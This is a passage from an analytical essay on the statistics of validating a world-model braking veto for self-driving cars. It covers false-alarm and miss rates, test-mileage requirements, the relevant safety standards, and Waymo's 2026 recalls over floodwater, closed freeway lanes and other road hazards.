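Real crashes are far rarer. US police record roughly six million a year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one per 530,000 miles, or about one per 20,000 hours at an average of 27 mph. In that time, the check would raise 288,000 false alarms for a single imminent crash. The police figures leave out many minor crashes, and a veto should also catch dangers that a human driver would have escaped. But even if real dangers were a hundred times more common, false alarms would still outnumber them by almost 3,000 to one.

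If a company would accept one needless stop per 100 hours, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 144,000 checks. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 430,000 independent checks of safe driving with no false alarms. For false alarms to be no more common than imminent crashes, the rate would have to be 1 in 28.8 million.

Needless braking by robotaxis has already led to collisions and injuries, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on world models and roadworks. It reports that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled almost 1,200 vehicles because they misjudged risks and braked hard when they shouldn't have.

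A designer could run the check only when something looks risky, such as a pedestrian near the kerb. If 1% of moments qualify, the car makes about 14 checks an hour, and with the same 1% false alarm rate it brakes needlessly once every seven hours. But false alarms are most likely in those moments. If the rate there is 8%, the car still brakes needlessly about once an hour.

### Waiting for another alarm

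Another remedy is to brake only after several alarms in a row. With one check every 2.5 s, even the second check comes too late, because a car at 50 km/h needs about 1.5 s of warning to stop. Confirming an alarm therefore requires a faster model. The bird's-eye-view and latent models that take around 20 ms could check ten times a second, but each of those 36,000 checks an hour could raise a false alarm.

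The table assumes ten checks a second and a false alarm on 1% of them. In the third column, false alarms occur independently. In the fourth, a false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating at the next check, as might happen if a shadow on the road caused it.

| Alarms needed in a row | Added delay | Needless braking, independent errors | Needless braking, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 360 an hour | 36 an hour |
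| 2 | 0.1 s | 3.6 an hour | 32 an hour |
| 4 | 0.3 s | once in 2,800 hours | 26 an hour |
| 11 | 1.0 s | practically never | 13 an hour |

If the errors are independent, waiting 0.3 s to confirm an alarm nearly solves the problem, and the car travels 4 m in that time. If the errors persist, waiting a full second still leaves 13 needless stops an hour, and reducing them to one per 100 hours would require a wait of almost 8 s. Persistent errors are the more realistic assumption because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A developer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

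Confirmation can also delay or lose true alarms. If a check detects a real danger 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will detect the danger four times in a row only 66% of the time.

The car can make up for some of the lost time by braking gently after the first alarm and firmly after confirmation. If confirmation takes half a second and the car keeps its speed meanwhile, it needs 20.7 m to stop, as in the pedestrian example. Braking at 2 m/s² while waiting cuts that to 18.6 m. The car would also slow slightly for no apparent reason after every false alarm, but passengers and the drivers behind would probably tolerate this better than an emergency stop.

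### How many dangers a test needs

A check that catches all 100 dangers in a test could still miss about 3% of dangers in the long run. A check with a 3% miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100, so the test can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. In general, when a test with n independent cases finds no misses, the highest miss rate it can't rule out at that confidence is about 3/n.

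| Dangers tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still possible | Driving needed to meet that many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 53 million miles |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 530 million miles |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 billion miles |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 16 billion miles |

The last column assumes one imminent crash per 530,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain about 375 imminent crashes. If a check had caught them all, that would support a miss rate of at most 0.8%. A single miss raises these limits by more than half. With one miss in 3,000, the limit is 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

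The larger a company's fleet, the lower the veto's miss rate needs to be. Waymo's latest recalls covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each vehicle drove ten hours a day and faced imminent crashes as often as human drivers do, the fleet would face about two a day. If nothing else prevented these crashes, a veto that missed 10% of them would allow one every four or five days, and one that missed 1% would allow one about every six weeks.

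Ordinary road testing falls far short of what relying on a veto would require, as Baidu's release test shows. Gasgoo quotes the head of Baidu's world-model team as saying that each version of the driving software must cover 700,000 km with a safety operator and no dangerous situations before it carries passengers. If that is accurate, the true rate could still be as high as one dangerous situation per 233,000 km. Showing with 95% confidence that a version crashes less often than American drivers do would take about 2.6 million km without a crash. The test also evaluates the whole car rather than the veto alone. If no dangerous situation arises, the test gives no information about whether a veto would catch one.

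### Fleets, replays and test tracks

A company can easily measure false alarms by running the check in shadow mode, where it records its results but can't brake the car. If the check rejects a plan and the car carries it out safely, the alarm was probably false. A fleet of 4,488 cars driving ten hours a day collects about 45,000 hours of this evidence daily, so an afternoon could be enough to measure a rate of one false alarm per 100 hours.

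Misses take longer to measure, but developers could do it with a large consumer fleet. If 700,000 cars each drove an hour a day, they would have about 35 crashes a day at the American rate, and 3,000 in about three months. Developers could review each recording to see whether the check had raised an alarm while there was still time to stop. This would work only if the cars save the sensor data from before a crash.

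The count has to start again with every new version of the model. Replaying the stored crashes through the new version, instead of waiting for new ones, is probably the most practical way to test for misses. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it catches the stored crashes, it may learn those particular cases, so they need to hold some back for a final test. Replayed traffic also can't show whether the fallback would have worked.

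Public accident videos provide more crashes for testing, though most show the crash from only one dashcam. Waymo says its World Model can convert such a video into the camera and lidar data its own car would have recorded, which would let a company test its check on crashes its cars never had. But the generator may share the weakness being tested. If it tends to make pedestrians vanish before impact, the check won't be tested on the collisions it is supposed to predict.

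A track test can show whether the whole system works, from the sensors to the tyres, on wet asphalt or with a dummy behind a parked van. If the car stops in all 300 runs, the failure rate for that setup is probably below 1%. That result is weak evidence of how the car would respond to a child on a scooter at dusk, so track tests are better for measuring delays and braking distances than for estimating how often the model will miss something unusual.

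### What standards and rules ask for

The main safety standards determine what the developer of a world-model veto has to argue and with what evidence, but they don't set a maximum miss rate.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. A chip failure that lets a dangerous plan through is such a fault. A world model with survivorship bias isn't faulty in this sense, since it works as designed. The standard still affects how a company can use the veto, because it lets developers divide a demanding safety requirement between two components, each held to a less strict requirement, only if the two are sufficiently independent. A monitor that shares an encoder with the planner would have difficulty meeting that condition.

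ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, such as low sun or a van that hides a pedestrian. They then have to argue that the remaining risk, including the risk from situations they haven't thought of, is acceptable. The standard applies to both missed hazards and needless emergency stops.

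ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, not a full standard. Developers who follow it have to justify their training and test data as well as the finished model. For a veto, they would have to show that the data include crashes and near misses, not just many miles of driving.

UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It also requires the company to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions hold once the vehicle is in service. If the safety case assumes one needless stop per 100 hours and the fleet averages one every 20, the company has to revise the argument.

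UN rules are more specific for some kinds of driving. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without supervision on motorways and similar roads. When another vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This has the same form as the warning time for the pedestrian, with braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 s. At a difference of 50 km/h it also gives 1.5 s. The UN rule for emergency braking systems, Regulation 152, also requires manufacturers to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicle goes into service.

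The US has not adopted these UN rules. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after a defect appears. Much of the public evidence about failures in automated cars therefore comes from recall reports.

### Floodwater and traffic cones

Waymo's 2026 recalls show that a mature system can still fail on ordinary hazards. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recall reports don't attribute any of the failures to a world-model veto, and DoNews warns against treating them simply as a defect of world models. But the failures are examples of what a veto would have to handle.

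On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

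The car had detected the danger but didn't respond correctly. A world model could have vetoed the plan only if it had learned what deep water does to a car, and very few recordings show that. A fixed rule to stop at any water of unknown depth wouldn't require that prediction, though it might also stop the car at harmless puddles. When Waymo presented its World Model in February, it had included a simulation of a flooded street with floating furniture. Simulated floods are useful for testing driving software, but they don't guarantee that the software will respond correctly to a real one.

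NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the software in the Bay Area events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or done both.

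A better forecast might not have helped with either cause. A closed lane is often empty for the next few seconds, so a rollout through it can correctly show no collision. A veto trained on crashes would then approve the plan, even though workers or machinery might be just beyond the rollout's horizon. The veto would need a separate rule against entering closed lanes, and it would have to recognise the cones. If it treated a closed lane only as one hazard to weigh against others, the car could still enter it.

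All 13 events happened on three days, seven of them on one day. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so those seven events are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones. Successes are related in the same way, so a thousand clean passes through one construction zone add little evidence about how the cars will handle a different one.

The first fix didn't prevent further incidents. Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June and had already begun to return to freeways. According to Rivers, the cars then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent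 hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped driving on freeways everywhere and filed a new recall, for which it is still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

An earlier Waymo software fix may also have failed, and NHTSA is investigating it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place.

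Claims Journal also describes a second recall in November, after a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had been following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. A veto that relied only on what the sensors could detect at each moment could make the same kind of error, because the officer's instruction still applies while the officer is out of sight.

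California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The October figures of eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days, give an idea of how much driving that could take. If the fleet drove on freeways as much as before, two weeks without an incident would suggest some drop in the rate, and showing a tenfold improvement would take about 20 weeks. It would take longer if incidents came in clusters, as these did. The restriction also covers testing, so Waymo can't collect this evidence on California's freeways while the restriction is in force.
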